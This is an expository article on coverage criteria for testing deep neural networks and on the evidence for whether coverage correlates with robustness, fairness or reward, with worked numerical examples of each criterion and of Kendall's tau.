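# Test coverage and its correlation with robustness, fairness and reward in deep learning models

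## What coverage was expected to show, and how the expectation is tested

Test coverage measures how much of a system a set of tests exercises. In ordinary software, it is usually the share of the program's code that runs during testing. Since 2017, researchers have applied the idea to deep neural networks, the kind of model that recognises images and generates text. A coverage criterion for a network is a rule for scoring a set of test inputs by the internal activity they produce. The oldest criterion, neuron coverage, is the share of the network's neurons whose output exceeds some threshold for at least one of the inputs.

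Researchers proposed these criteria expecting higher coverage to go with a better model, especially a more robust one. To test this, one measures coverage and model quality and checks whether they rise together. The result depends a good deal on which things are compared and on whether another factor, such as the number of tests, raises both scores.

### Neurons, test suites and adversarial examples

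A neural network takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns an output, such as a probability for each of ten labels. Layers of neurons lie in between. Each neuron multiplies the values x₁, x₂ and so on that it receives from the previous layer by weights, adds them up, adds a constant b (its bias), and passes the sum through a non-linear function f. The result is the neuron's activation:

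a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

A common choice for f is ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Suppose a neuron receives 0.5 and 0.8, with weights 1 and −0.5 and a bias of 0.2. The sum is 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.3, so the activation is 0.3. The neuron counts as activated if the tester sets the threshold at 0.25, but not at 0.5. Training sets the weights and biases by running examples through the network, measuring the error in the output and adjusting the numbers to reduce it.

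A test suite is the set of inputs used to test the model. For an image classifier, each test case is an image with its correct label.

Networks that do well on ordinary test images can fail on images that look almost the same to a person. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) defines it as an input x + δ that a model F labels differently from x, where the size of the perturbation δ is below a bound ε. Size can be measured as the number of changed pixels, the Euclidean distance between the two images, or the largest change to any single pixel.

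Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep its correct output under such changes. In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) distinguish local from global robustness. A model is locally robust at an input x if every input within distance δ of x gets the same label as x. It is globally robust if, for any two inputs within distance δ of each other, the outputs differ by no more than ε. The verification methods that Dong and colleagues knew could not prove either property for a large network, so researchers estimate robustness instead, for instance from the share of attacks that succeed.

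### The analogy with code coverage

Statement coverage, the simplest kind of code coverage, is the fraction of a program's executable statements that a test suite runs. Decision coverage counts branches, and path coverage counts whole routes through the program. Programmers measure coverage because a test cannot reveal a bug in a line it never runs. After writing tests, they look for code that no test has run, add tests that run it, and fix the bugs they find.

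Yan and colleagues map each part of this cycle onto neural networks. The model corresponds to the program, and its training data to the initial tests. An activated neuron corresponds to an executed statement, a pattern of activated neurons to a path, and a misclassified input to a bug. Retraining, which means training the model again with generated test inputs added to its data, corresponds to fixing the bug. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, describes how a tool searches for new inputs automatically. The tool mutates seed inputs, uses the coverage of the results to decide which seeds to mutate next and how, and stops when coverage reaches a target or the computing budget runs out.

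Inputs that exercise more of the network are expected to reveal more faults, and retraining on those inputs is expected to give a better model. Guo and colleagues call the first expectation the underlying assumption of coverage-guided testing, and in 2025 they still listed the correlation between structural coverage and testing objectives among the field's open challenges.

Part of the difficulty is that neurons differ from program statements. A statement either runs or does not, and a test that runs it for the first time has reached new functionality. A neuron's output is a continuous number, and the tester chooses the threshold at which the neuron counts as "activated". Yan and colleagues suggest that the meaning of a model's behaviour may lie in the distribution of all its activations together, rather than in which neurons crossed the threshold.

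The reason low code coverage is informative also doesn't apply to neural networks. A test suite with 40% statement coverage is certain to miss every bug confined to the other 60% of statements, because it never runs them. But an ordinary network computes every neuron's output for every input, whether or not that output exceeds the threshold for counting as active. The network can misclassify an image while few of its neurons count as active, so a suite with low neuron coverage may still expose many failures.

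The analogy between retraining and bug fixing is even looser. A programmer typically fixes a bug by changing a few lines, whereas retraining can shift weights throughout the network. Dong and colleagues remark that the outcome may be "like a new model", because the optimisation involves a lot of randomness and has few theoretical guarantees. The retrained model may handle the added inputs correctly and still be no harder to attack with new ones.

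### Neuron coverage in testing standards

Standards bodies took up the idea early. ISO/IEC's *Software and systems engineering* (2020), technical report TR 29119-11, gives guidelines on testing AI-based systems and includes a chapter on white-box testing of neural networks, meaning tests based on the model's internals. The first coverage measure it lists is neuron coverage, followed by threshold, sign-change, value-change, sign-sign and layer coverage. The final draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a newer specification on testing AI systems that was published in November 2025, contains a clause on "specialist test coverage measures".

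Inclusion in a standard does not show that a coverage measure works. The consultancy Johner Institute, in its critical review *ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 on testing AI/ML software*, objects that the 2020 ISO/IEC report does not explain how valid its coverage measures are. It also points out that the report counts a neuron as activated when its output is greater than zero. This threshold suits ReLU, whose output is often exactly zero. But the output of the sigmoid, another common activation function, is always positive, so a single image would give 100% coverage.

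The International Software Testing Qualifications Board, which certifies software testers, teaches neuron coverage with more caution. Its *Certified Tester AI Testing Syllabus* (Dussa-Zieger, Reid and colleagues, 2026) lists neuron coverage with two refinements that use the range of each neuron's output, and recommends these measures mainly for finding parts of a network that the tests have not exercised. High structural coverage does not guarantee that a network will cope with real-world variation, according to the syllabus, because a network can produce the right activations for the wrong reasons. It therefore recommends that testers also use other techniques, such as adversarial testing.

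### Kendall's tau

Most studies that test the expectation report Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. Dong and colleagues chose it after plotting their data and seeing no linear trend. Tau uses only the order of the cases, so it does not require a linear relationship or normally distributed scores.

To calculate it, take every possible pair of cases. A pair is concordant if the case with the higher coverage also has the higher quality, and discordant if it has the lower quality. With n cases and no ties there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and

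tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Suppose five models, listed from lowest to highest coverage, have robustness ranks 3, 1, 4, 5 and 2. A pair of models is concordant if coverage and robustness rank them in the same order, and discordant if they rank them in opposite orders. Identifying each model by its robustness rank, the six concordant pairs are (3, 4), (3, 5), (1, 4), (1, 5), (1, 2) and (4, 5), and the four discordant pairs are (3, 1), (3, 2), (4, 2) and (5, 2). With ten pairs in total, tau = (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2.

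A tau of 1 means that the rankings by coverage and by robustness agree completely, and a tau of −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. A tau of 0.2 means that they agree on the order of 60% of the pairs of models, compared with 50% expected by chance. With only five models, a tau of 0.2 is not evidence of a correlation, because 49 of the 120 possible orders of five robustness ranks give a tau at least that high.

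Dong and colleagues use the Guilford scale to describe the strength of a correlation. Ignoring the sign, a value below 0.4 is low, 0.4 to 0.7 is moderate, and above 0.7 is high (above 0.9, very high). A tau of 0.4 means that 70% of pairs are in the right order, and a tau of 0.7 means that 85% are. The labels are somewhat strict for tau because it is usually smaller than the Pearson coefficient on the same data. For normally distributed scores, a Pearson correlation of 0.7 corresponds to a tau of about 0.49.

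The statistical significance of tau depends on the number of cases as well as on its size, so a low tau can be significant with thousands of cases, while a moderate one may not be with a dozen. Tied scores require a modified formula, and tau is undefined if a criterion gives every model the same score, as happens when coverage reaches 100% for all of them.

### The evidence on code coverage

Yan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that numerous seminal studies had proven that higher coverage suggests better software, and they called the correlation "well established". But Inozemtseva and Holmes, in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014), had reviewed twelve studies of coverage and fault detection and found little agreement on how strong the relationship was. Eight reported some correlation that did not depend on the number of tests, but in several of these it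 appeared, or became substantial, only at very high coverage.

Inozemtseva and Holmes then ran their own larger experiment on five open-source Java systems of about 80,000 to 724,000 lines, each with a test suite written by its developers. From each developer suite they randomly drew 1,000 suites of 3 tests, 1,000 of 10, 1,000 of 30, and so on up to suites of 3,000 tests where the program had enough, for a total of 31,000 suites. They measured each suite's statement coverage, decision coverage and modified condition coverage, a more demanding criterion similar to one that US aviation rules require for the most critical aircraft software.

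Inozemtseva and Holmes used mutants to measure how well a test suite found faults. A mutant is a copy of the program with one small change, such as a reversed condition or a deleted method call, and a suite kills it if at least one of the suite's tests fails on it. Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can kill them. Inozemtseva and Holmes assumed this was true of every mutant the full developer suite missed and excluded those mutants, which made up as much as 35% of the total in one program.

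They scored each suite in two ways. The raw score is the share of all remaining mutants that the suite kills, and the normalised score counts only mutants in code the suite runs. In their example, suite A covers 50% of the code and kills 80% of the mutants there, while suite B covers 60% and kills 70%. If the mutants lie evenly across the code, B has the higher raw score, 42% against 40%, although A tests its part of the program more thoroughly. Coverage is in effect a factor in the raw score, so the two are almost bound to correlate to some degree.

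With all suite sizes thrown together, Inozemtseva and Holmes found these values of tau for statement coverage:

| Program | Coverage and raw score | Coverage and normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| Apache POI | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Closure Compiler | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| HSQLDB | 0.81 | −0.35 |
| JFreeChart | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Joda Time | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The suites with high coverage mostly had more tests, so suite size may explain why these figures appear to support coverage strongly. The exception is the normalised score for HSQLDB, where the larger suites ran a lot of code without killing many mutants in it.

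### How test-suite size can create a correlation

Adding an input to a test suite never lowers its coverage, because any statement or neuron that an earlier test reached still counts as covered. It never lowers the number of failures found either. Both numbers therefore rise as a suite grows, even if coverage is unrelated to which failures are found.

In an invented example, a tester draws twelve suites of images for one classifier, four at each of three sizes, and records each suite's neuron coverage and the number of images the classifier misclassifies.

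| Images per suite | Coverage of the four suites (%) | Failures, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30, 31, 32, 33 | 2, 4, 1, 3 |
| 100 | 50, 51, 52, 53 | 23, 21, 24, 22 |
| 1,000 | 70, 71, 72, 73 | 221, 224, 223, 222 |

Within each row, three of the six pairs are concordant and three are discordant, so tau is 0, and coverage does not predict which of two equal-sized suites finds more failures. The whole table has 66 pairs. The 48 pairs of suites with different sizes are all concordant, because a bigger suite has both higher coverage and more failures, and the other 18 cancel out. Tau is therefore 48/66, or 0.73, which is high on the usual scale but due entirely to suite size. If the tester divides the failures by the number of images, tau over all twelve suites falls to 0.

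In the Java data, too, the correlation always dropped when Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites of the same size. For Joda Time it fell from 0.80–0.85 to essentially zero. For Apache POI the correlation with the raw score fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the size, which is still enough to be useful. In general, coverage at fixed size had a low correlation with the normalised score and a moderate one with the raw score. The stricter criteria did no better than statement coverage, and all three agreed so closely (tau of 0.91 or 0.92 between any two) that they seemed to measure the same thing. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that low coverage is a useful warning but that high coverage does not indicate an effective suite. However, their random suites rarely reached very high coverage, so they may have missed a relationship that exists only at that level.

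At the same conference, Gopinath and colleagues reported a seemingly opposite result in *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014). They argued that practitioners seldom compare several suites for one program and usually want to judge the single suite they have. They therefore compared many open-source projects, each with its own suite, and found that statement coverage predicted mutant kills better than block, branch or path coverage.

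Gopinath and Holmes later took up the conflict together, with six other researchers, in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set* (Chen et al., 2020). The paper rejects the view that suite size is a confounder, an outside cause that produces a misleading link between coverage and fault detection. Developers write tests to exercise a feature or reach uncovered code, and the number of tests follows from that rather than from a target. Coverage and size are so closely tied that holding one fixed necessarily weakens the other's correlation with fault detection, and there is no good way to say which of them "explains" the faults. Several causal explanations fit the same drop in correlation: size may drive coverage, coverage may drive size, or a developer's wish for good tests may drive both.

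Chen and colleagues also point out that the Pearson correlation between a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a suite catches a fault, and a continuous, normally distributed score cannot exceed about 0.8. The limit falls as the outcome becomes more lopsided. In one of their examples, 23 of the 6,068 tests in a pool detect a particular fault, and a random tenth of the pool catches it 91% of the time. This imbalance alone limits the correlation to 0.56, so a reader using the usual verbal scale would describe even a perfect relationship as moderate.

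These objections weaken some experiments more than others. The ceiling applies to yes-or-no outcomes, so it doesn't affect Inozemtseva and Holmes, who measured the share of mutants killed. They also picked the suite size before drawing the tests, so size was a common cause of coverage and kills within their experiment. Chen and colleagues undermine the generalization from randomly drawn suites to the suites that developers write. That generalization is often easier to justify for neural networks. Test inputs need correct labels, labels cost money, and a tester may have a budget for a set number of images, which makes equal-sized suites a natural comparison.

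In another experiment, which may be the most useful in their paper, Chen and colleagues built test suites for 231 real faults by picking tests at random, one at a time, and keeping only those that added coverage. These suites were more likely to catch the fault than random suites of the same size. So coverage can help testers choose the next test even where a finished suite's coverage score correlates only weakly with its quality.

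### Four comparisons under one name

Gopinath and colleagues compared test suites across programs, while Inozemtseva and Holmes compared suites within one program. Both reported a correlation with coverage, but they asked different questions. Research on neural networks uses the term "correlation with coverage" for at least four study designs.

One design runs many models on a single test suite. Dong and colleagues ran 100 image classifiers on the standard test images of their datasets and asked whether models with higher coverage were more robust. Suite size cannot distort the result, because every model for a dataset is tested on the same images. But the models differ in other ways. A network with wide layers may have lower coverage than one with narrow layers for reasons unrelated to robustness. Retrained versions of one network also resemble each other, so 100 models amount to fewer than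 100 independent observations. A strong correlation would mean that one could use coverage to rank finished models by robustness. It would not show whether more thorough testing improves a model, since no model in the comparison has been tested more than another.

A researcher can instead run many test suites on one model. This is the counterpart of the Java experiment, and it can show whether coverage is higher for suites that expose more failures. The suites need to be equal in size and contain similar shares of adversarial examples. Adversarial examples cause failures by construction, and they may also push neurons to unusual values. If they do, and some suites contain more of them than others, coverage and failures will rise together because both reflect the share of adversarial inputs. Even with these controls, the result describes differences between suites, not models, because only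 one model is tested.

Comparing the same model before and after retraining comes closest to testing what coverage was originally expected to show. The researcher correlates the change in coverage with the change in robustness, which largely removes the effect of differences between architectures. But adding training inputs increases the amount of data as well as the coverage. In the experiment by Yan and colleagues, for example, each training set had 250 more images than the one before. Attributing an improvement to coverage therefore requires a control model retrained on the same number of inputs of the same kind, selected without regard to coverage.

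The before-and-after design also works for bias mitigation, meaning changes intended to make a model fairer. The researcher can hold the test suite fixed, so that any change in coverage comes from the model. But coverage can change even when the model's behavior doesn't. In a simple ReLU network, doubling one layer's weights and biases doubles its activations, and halving the next layer's weights then keeps every output the same. More neurons in the first of these layers may now exceed a fixed threshold, so neuron coverage can rise unless the criterion first rescales each layer's activations.

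The last design follows one agent through successive episodes. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards, and an episode is one run of its task from start to finish. Researchers can calculate coverage and total reward for each episode and correlate the two. The agent's own actions, rather than a tester, determine its inputs. Episode length can distort the correlation just as suite size can when testers choose the inputs. In a game that gives a point for every step survived, a longer episode means more reward and also more inputs, which increase coverage. Training time can have the same effect if both coverage and reward rise as the agent learns. Neighbouring episodes also resemble each other, so a thousand of them provide less evidence than a thousand independent cases, and a significance test that ignores this will overstate the significance of the correlation.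 A high correlation would mean that coverage tracked reward across those episodes, but it would not show which of two trained agents is better or whether activating more neurons contributed to the reward.

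## How the coverage criteria are computed

Each of these comparisons needs a coverage score, which depends on the criterion and on settings that the tester chooses. For every criterion, the tester runs the test suite through the network and records the activations. The criteria differ in how much of that record they use. Neuron coverage checks only whether each neuron was activated, while Neural Coverage, a later criterion, uses the variances and covariances of all the neurons in a layer.

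A small example makes the differences visible. It has one layer of three neurons, and on the training data each neuron's output ranged from 0 to 1. The tester adds four inputs, one at a time:

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 |
| x2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| x3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.6 |
| x4 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

In the formulas below, T is the test suite, |N| is the number of neurons, and φ(x, n) is the output of neuron n on input x.

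### Neuron coverage

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, introduced neuron coverage (NC) along with a tool that generates test inputs to raise it. In symbols, with t as the threshold:

NC = (number of neurons n with φ(x, n) > t for at least one x in T) / |N|

NC has one parameter, the threshold t. NC rises when an input activates a neuron that no earlier input activated. With t = 0.5, x1 activates neuron 1 and x2 activates neuron 3, so NC is 2/3 after two inputs. Inputs x3 and x4 don't raise it, because x3 activates the same two neurons and x4 brings neuron 2 only to 0.4.

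The formula for neuron coverage (NC) in *DeepXplore* has a "for all" sign where the text has "at least one". *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reprints the formula with the same sign. Read literally, the formula would count only neurons that every input activates, so NC would be 0 after x1 and x2, and adding tests could never raise it.

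Pei and colleagues also rescale the activations when a network's layers produce outputs in different ranges. For each input, they subtract the layer's lowest output from every output in the layer and divide by the difference between the highest and the lowest, so that all values lie between 0 and 1. Doubling every activation in a layer then leaves NC unchanged. But the most active neuron in a layer always gets the value 1, so it counts as activated even if its raw output is tiny. (The example uses raw outputs.)

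The argument for NC was that each neuron tends to detect its own feature of the input, so a suite that activates more neurons exercises more of what the network has learned. Pei and colleagues supported this with a digit classifier in which an image activated about 84 of the 268 neurons. Two images of the same digit shared 74 activated neurons on average, compared with 46 for two images of different digits.

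### Criteria that use the training range

*DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) records each neuron's lowest and highest outputs on the training data to separate its usual behaviour from its rare behaviour. It uses only these two values because estimating the full distribution of every neuron's output would take too much computation in a realistic network. The paper calls the interval between them the neuron's major function region, and everything outside it the corner-case region.

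k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) divides the interval into k equal sections and counts how many of them the suite reaches:

KMNC = (number of sections reached, summed over all neurons) / (k × |N|)

With k = 2, the example has six sections. x1 covers three of them, and x2 adds the lower half of neuron 1's range and the upper half of neuron 3's, which brings the score to 5/6. x3 and x4 don't raise it, because their values fall in sections already covered, except for x4's value of 1.2 for neuron 1, which lies outside the range and isn't counted. The upper half of neuron 2's range remains uncovered.

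An input can reach at most one section per neuron, so a suite needs at least k inputs for full KMNC. A large k delays saturation, but it makes the score depend on the number of tests. Outliers in the training data also affect the score. A single training image that raised a neuron's activation to 10 would make that neuron's sections ten times as wide, and most test inputs would fall into the lowest ones.

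Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) and strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) measure how much of the corner-case region the suite reaches. Let U be the number of neurons that at least one test input pushes above their training maximum, and L the number that at least one input pushes below their minimum. In the notation of Yan and colleagues, slightly simplified:

NBC = (U + L) / (2 × |N|)

SNAC = U / |N|

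Neither formula has a parameter to tune, but both depend on the training set. In the example, both scores are 0 until x4 raises neuron 1's output to 1.2, which brings NBC to 1/6 and SNAC to 1/3. Because only out-of-range neuron outputs count, an input that looks ordinary to a person can raise these scores, and a misclassified input can leave them at 0.

If a ReLU neuron outputs 0 for some training image, no test input can push it below its training range. When this holds for every neuron, L is always 0, so NBC is always half of SNAC and cannot exceed 1/2. The two criteria then rank any set of suites or models identically.

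### Criteria that rank the neurons in a layer

Ma and colleagues also proposed two criteria that need no threshold and no training range. For each input, the tester notes which k neurons have the highest outputs in each layer. (This k has nothing to do with the k of KMNC.) Top-k neuron coverage (TKNC) is the share of neurons that are ever on such a list:

TKNC = (number of neurons among the top k of their layer for at least one x in T) / |N|

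With k = 1, neuron 1 has the highest output on x1, x3 and x4, and neuron 3 has the highest on x2. TKNC reaches 2/3 after two inputs and stays there. TKNC depends only on the order of the outputs, so raising neuron 1's output from 0.9 to 1.2 has no effect.

Top-k neuron patterns (TKNP) counts combinations. An input's pattern is the list of its top-k sets, one for each layer:

TKNP = number of distinct patterns (top-k set in layer 1, …, top-k set in layer L) over all x in T

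Here L is the number of layers. With k = 1, the example produces two patterns, "neuron 1" and "neuron 3". TKNP is a count rather than a share. The number of possible patterns multiplies with each added layer. For k = 1, three layers of three neurons allow 27 patterns, and ten such layers allow 59,049.

In a real network, almost every input may therefore form its own pattern. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, measured TKNP with k = 10 on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The 10,000 test images produced 10,000 patterns. They also made 100,000 images by adding faint random noise to only 100 photographs, and these produced 100,000 patterns, so at that setting TKNP simply counts the inputs. With k = 50, the same two sets produced 1,034 and 1,823 patterns.

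### Thresholds and saturation

Changing a parameter can alter the score more than changing the tests. Here are the running scores for the example under several settings:

| Criterion | After x1 | After x2 | After x3 | After x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC, t = 0.25 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| NC, t = 0.5 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| NC, t = 0.85 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| KMNC, k = 2 | 3/6 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 5/6 |
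| KMNC, k = 4 | 3/12 | 5/12 | 7/12 | 9/12 |
| NBC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| SNAC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| TKNC, k = 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| TKNC, k = 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| TKNP, k = 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The same four inputs give an NC of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the threshold. Input x3 adds no coverage under most settings, but it raises KMNC when k = 4.

Harel-Canada and colleagues found such differences in eight real networks, using suites of 100 images. The table gives NC for the unaltered images, averaged across the eight networks and for two of them individually, FCNet5 (a digit classifier with 478 neurons) and DenseNet121 (a photograph classifier with 563,210 neurons).

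| Threshold | Average of eight networks | FCNet5 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.6% | 96.1% | 96.5% |
| 0.2 | 22.8% | 61.2% | 12.9% |
| 0.5 | 4.8% | 15.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.75 | 1.2% | 4.3% | 0.2% |

DenseNet121 had the highest coverage of the eight networks at threshold 0 and the lowest at 0.75. Changing the threshold can therefore reverse part of a ranking of models by NC, even when the models and images stay the same.

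At threshold 0, NC is also nearly saturated, so further tests can barely raise it. Harel-Canada and colleagues built an attack that deliberately increases coverage. It raised DenseNet121's NC by at most 0.06% of its starting value at threshold 0, but by up to 32% at threshold 0.75. They therefore consider threshold 0 a poor choice for comparisons.

A few inputs can go a long way even at a high threshold. Pei and colleagues ran three digit classifiers with a threshold of 0.75. Ten random images covered 26% to 33% of the neurons, and the complete test set of 10,000 images covered 58% to 84%. So a thousandth of the images achieved between a third and a half of the full set's coverage, roughly. Their generation tool then reached 100% on all 15 networks they tested, starting from between 6 and 35 seed inputs per dataset. (For the image and driving networks, they left out the fully connected layers,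 whose neurons were very hard to activate.)

Yuan and colleagues found that the CIFAR-10 training images alone give ResNet-50 100% coverage at a threshold of 0.2. In BigGAN, a network that generates images, inputs for all ten CIFAR-10 classes covered 99.97% of neurons at a threshold of 0.25. Inputs for a single class, a tenth as many, covered 99.95%, so a tester relying only on the score would see almost no benefit in testing the other nine classes.

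Even near-saturation is a problem for correlation studies. If every suite scores between 99.9% and 100%, the ranking by coverage may depend on a handful of neurons. An extremely high threshold has a similar effect because most suites then score close to 0.

### Surprise adequacy

In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) objected that counting neurons gives little information about an individual input. NBC, for instance, records that a neuron's output left the training range but not by how far. They instead compare an input's activation trace, the list of neuron activations it produces, with the traces of the training inputs. They argue that a good test suite contains inputs that range from familiar to surprising.

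To continue the example, suppose the training set had just three inputs. One had the trace (1, 0, 0) and belonged to class A. The other two had the traces (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) and belonged to class B. Each neuron's training range is then 0 to 1, as assumed above.

Likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA) estimates how densely the training traces lie around the new one. The method, kernel density estimation, places a bell-shaped bump on every training trace and averages the heights of the bumps at the new trace. If α(x) is the trace of x, x₁ to x_M are the training inputs and K is the bump:

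f(x) = (1/M) × [K(α(x) − α(x₁)) + … + K(α(x) − α(x_M))]

LSA(x) = −log f(x)

A rarer trace has a lower density f and therefore a higher LSA. The tester must choose a layer, a cut-off for dropping neurons whose output hardly varies, and the width of the kernels used to estimate f. For classifiers, Kim, Feldt and Yoo compare an input only with training inputs that the network assigns to the same class.

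The width of the Gaussian bumps can affect which input looks most surprising. With a standard deviation of 0.5, comparing the four test inputs with all three training traces gives LSA values of 1.88, 1.70, 2.11 and 2.23 for x1 to x4, so x4 is the most surprising. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the LSA of x3 rises to 2.46 and that of x4 falls to 1.58.

Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) works only for classifiers. It uses two distances. The first, dist_a, is the distance from the trace of x to the nearest training trace among inputs that the network assigns to the same class as x. The second, dist_b, is the distance from that training trace to the nearest trace of any other class.

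DSA(x) = dist_a / dist_b

A high DSA means x is far from its own class, compared with the gap between that class and the nearest other class. Suppose the network assigns x2 to class B and the other inputs to class A. For x3, the nearest class A trace is (1, 0, 0), which is 0.67 away. The class B trace nearest to that one is (0, 0, 1), which is 1.41 away from it, so the DSA is 0.47. The values for x1, x2 and x4 are 0.22, 0.16 and 0.35. The most surprising input is x3 because it lies between the two classes, even though it activates no new neurons and stays within the training range.

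LSA and DSA describe single inputs. To score a suite, Kim, Feldt and Yoo divide the interval from 0 to an upper bound into equal buckets and count those that contain at least one input:

surprise coverage = (number of buckets with at least one input) / (number of buckets)

The score rises when an input's surprise falls in a bucket that no earlier input covered, so a mildly surprising input can add as much as an extremely surprising one. The buckets need an upper bound because surprise has no natural maximum, and an extremely surprising input may be irrelevant, such as a traffic sign shown to an animal classifier. In the example, coverage is 4/5 with five buckets up to a DSA of 0.5, but 2/5 with five buckets up to 2. Yuan and colleagues also found that coverage depended on bucket width. On ResNet-50, the CIFAR-10 test images covered 196 new LSA buckets of width 1 but only 7 of width 100.

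### Neural Coverage and the case for a continuous measure

Yuan and colleagues think that all these criteria share a mistake: they treat a neuron, or the distance between traces, as something to sort into discrete states. A neuron below the threshold can still affect the prediction. Neurons in a layer also work together, so two outputs that are each unremarkable may form an unusual combination. Their paper, presented at the software-engineering conference ICSE in 2023, sets out eight requirements for a coverage criterion:

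1. It describes a neuron's continuous output precisely.
2. It takes account of correlations between neurons.
3. It analyses how the outputs of a layer are distributed.
4. It responds to the density of that distribution, including sparse regions.
5. It can incorporate information from the training data.
6. It allows computation with matrix operations, which modern hardware speeds up.
7. Its cost of adding a new input is small and constant.
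8. It has no parameters for the tester to tune.

They judge that NC meets three of the eight requirements and that no earlier criterion meets all eight. Their own criterion, Neural Coverage (NLC), meets all eight, but this is less impressive because they wrote the requirements and designed NLC in the same paper.

NLC records the covariance matrix of each layer. The variance of a neuron is the average squared distance of its output from its mean. The covariance of two neurons is the average product of their distances from their means: positive if they tend to rise together, negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. NLC adds up the absolute values of all the entries, divides by their number, and sums over the layers. For layers l with m_l neurons each:

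NLC = Σ_l (1 / m_l²) × Σ_i Σ_j |cov(n_i, n_j)|

The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance. After x1 and x2 in the example, the variances of neurons 1, 2 and 3 are 0.16, 0 and 0.0625, and the covariance of neurons 1 and 3 is −0.1. The matrix contains that covariance twice, so NLC = (0.16 + 0.0625 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 9 = 0.047. The score rises as outputs spread out and as neurons vary together more strongly, in either direction.

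In one of three comparisons of the criteria, Yuan and colleagues assumed that a real test set is more diverse than any number of noisy copies of 100 of its images, and checked which criteria increased most for the test set. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the test set increased NLC by 1.03 over the training data. A set of noisy copies of the same size increased it by 0.05, and a set ten times that size by 0.47. NC at a threshold of 0.75 increased most for the large set of copies, by 4.5 percentage points against 2.2 for the test set. Most of the older criteria also scored the largest suite highest, which suggests that they respond more to the number of inputs than to their variety.

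Yuan and colleagues then compared the test images with adversarial examples from two standard attacks, PGD and CW. NLC, NBC, SNAC and DSA-based coverage were higher for the adversarial examples on all three networks, whereas NC and TKNC were lower. To find out whether the criteria responded to failures or only to the perturbations, they perturbed 1,000 test images without changing the network's predictions. The images with CW perturbations raised ResNet-50's NBC by 3.3%, although the full test set, ten times as large, had not raised it. NLC was lower for the perturbed images than for the test set in every case.

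In the remaining experiment, a tool mutated images and kept each valid mutant that raised coverage under the chosen criterion. On CIFAR-10, the tool produced 10,000 images with NLC, of which ResNet-50 misclassified 8,716. It produced 1,817 images with NC (1,063 misclassified) and only 10 with NBC (8 misclassified). Random mutation produced 10,000 images (4,730 misclassified), but this baseline did not check whether the mutated images were still valid.

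### The dispute over Neural Coverage

Meeting requirements 1 and 8 means giving up monotonicity, the property that an added test never lowers the score. NC, KMNC and code coverage are monotonic, but a variance is not. Monotonicity is not one of the eight requirements. In the example, adding x3 lowers NLC from 0.047 to 0.032 because x3's outputs lie closer to the means than those of x1 and x2.

Yuan and colleagues acknowledged the problem and proposed updating the score only when a new input would increase it and discarding the input otherwise. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that this makes the problem worse. Two of the five critics, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, also devised surprise adequacy, one of the approaches that Yuan and colleagues had criticised, but their main objection is arithmetical.

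If two inputs give a neuron activations of +10 and −10, the mean is 0 and the variance is 100. Adding two inputs with activations of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25) / 4 = 62.5, although the larger suite tests everything the smaller one did. Under the proposed fix, the tester discards the new inputs and the score stays at 100. But the score then depends on the order of the inputs. If +5 and −5 come first, they give a variance of 25, and adding +10 and −10 raises it only to 62.5.

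The three-neuron layer behaves the same way. In the order x1, x2, x3, x4, the fix discards x3 and NLC ends at 0.083. If x3 comes first, the fix keeps every input and NLC ends at 0.065.

The fix also discards many ordinary inputs. For a single neuron, adding an input to n earlier ones raises the variance of the neuron's outputs only if the new output's squared distance from the earlier mean exceeds (n + 1)/n times the earlier variance. In a large suite, the new output must therefore be more than about one standard deviation from the mean. Inputs that produce outputs closer to the mean do not affect the score, though they may be most of what the network processes in everyday use.

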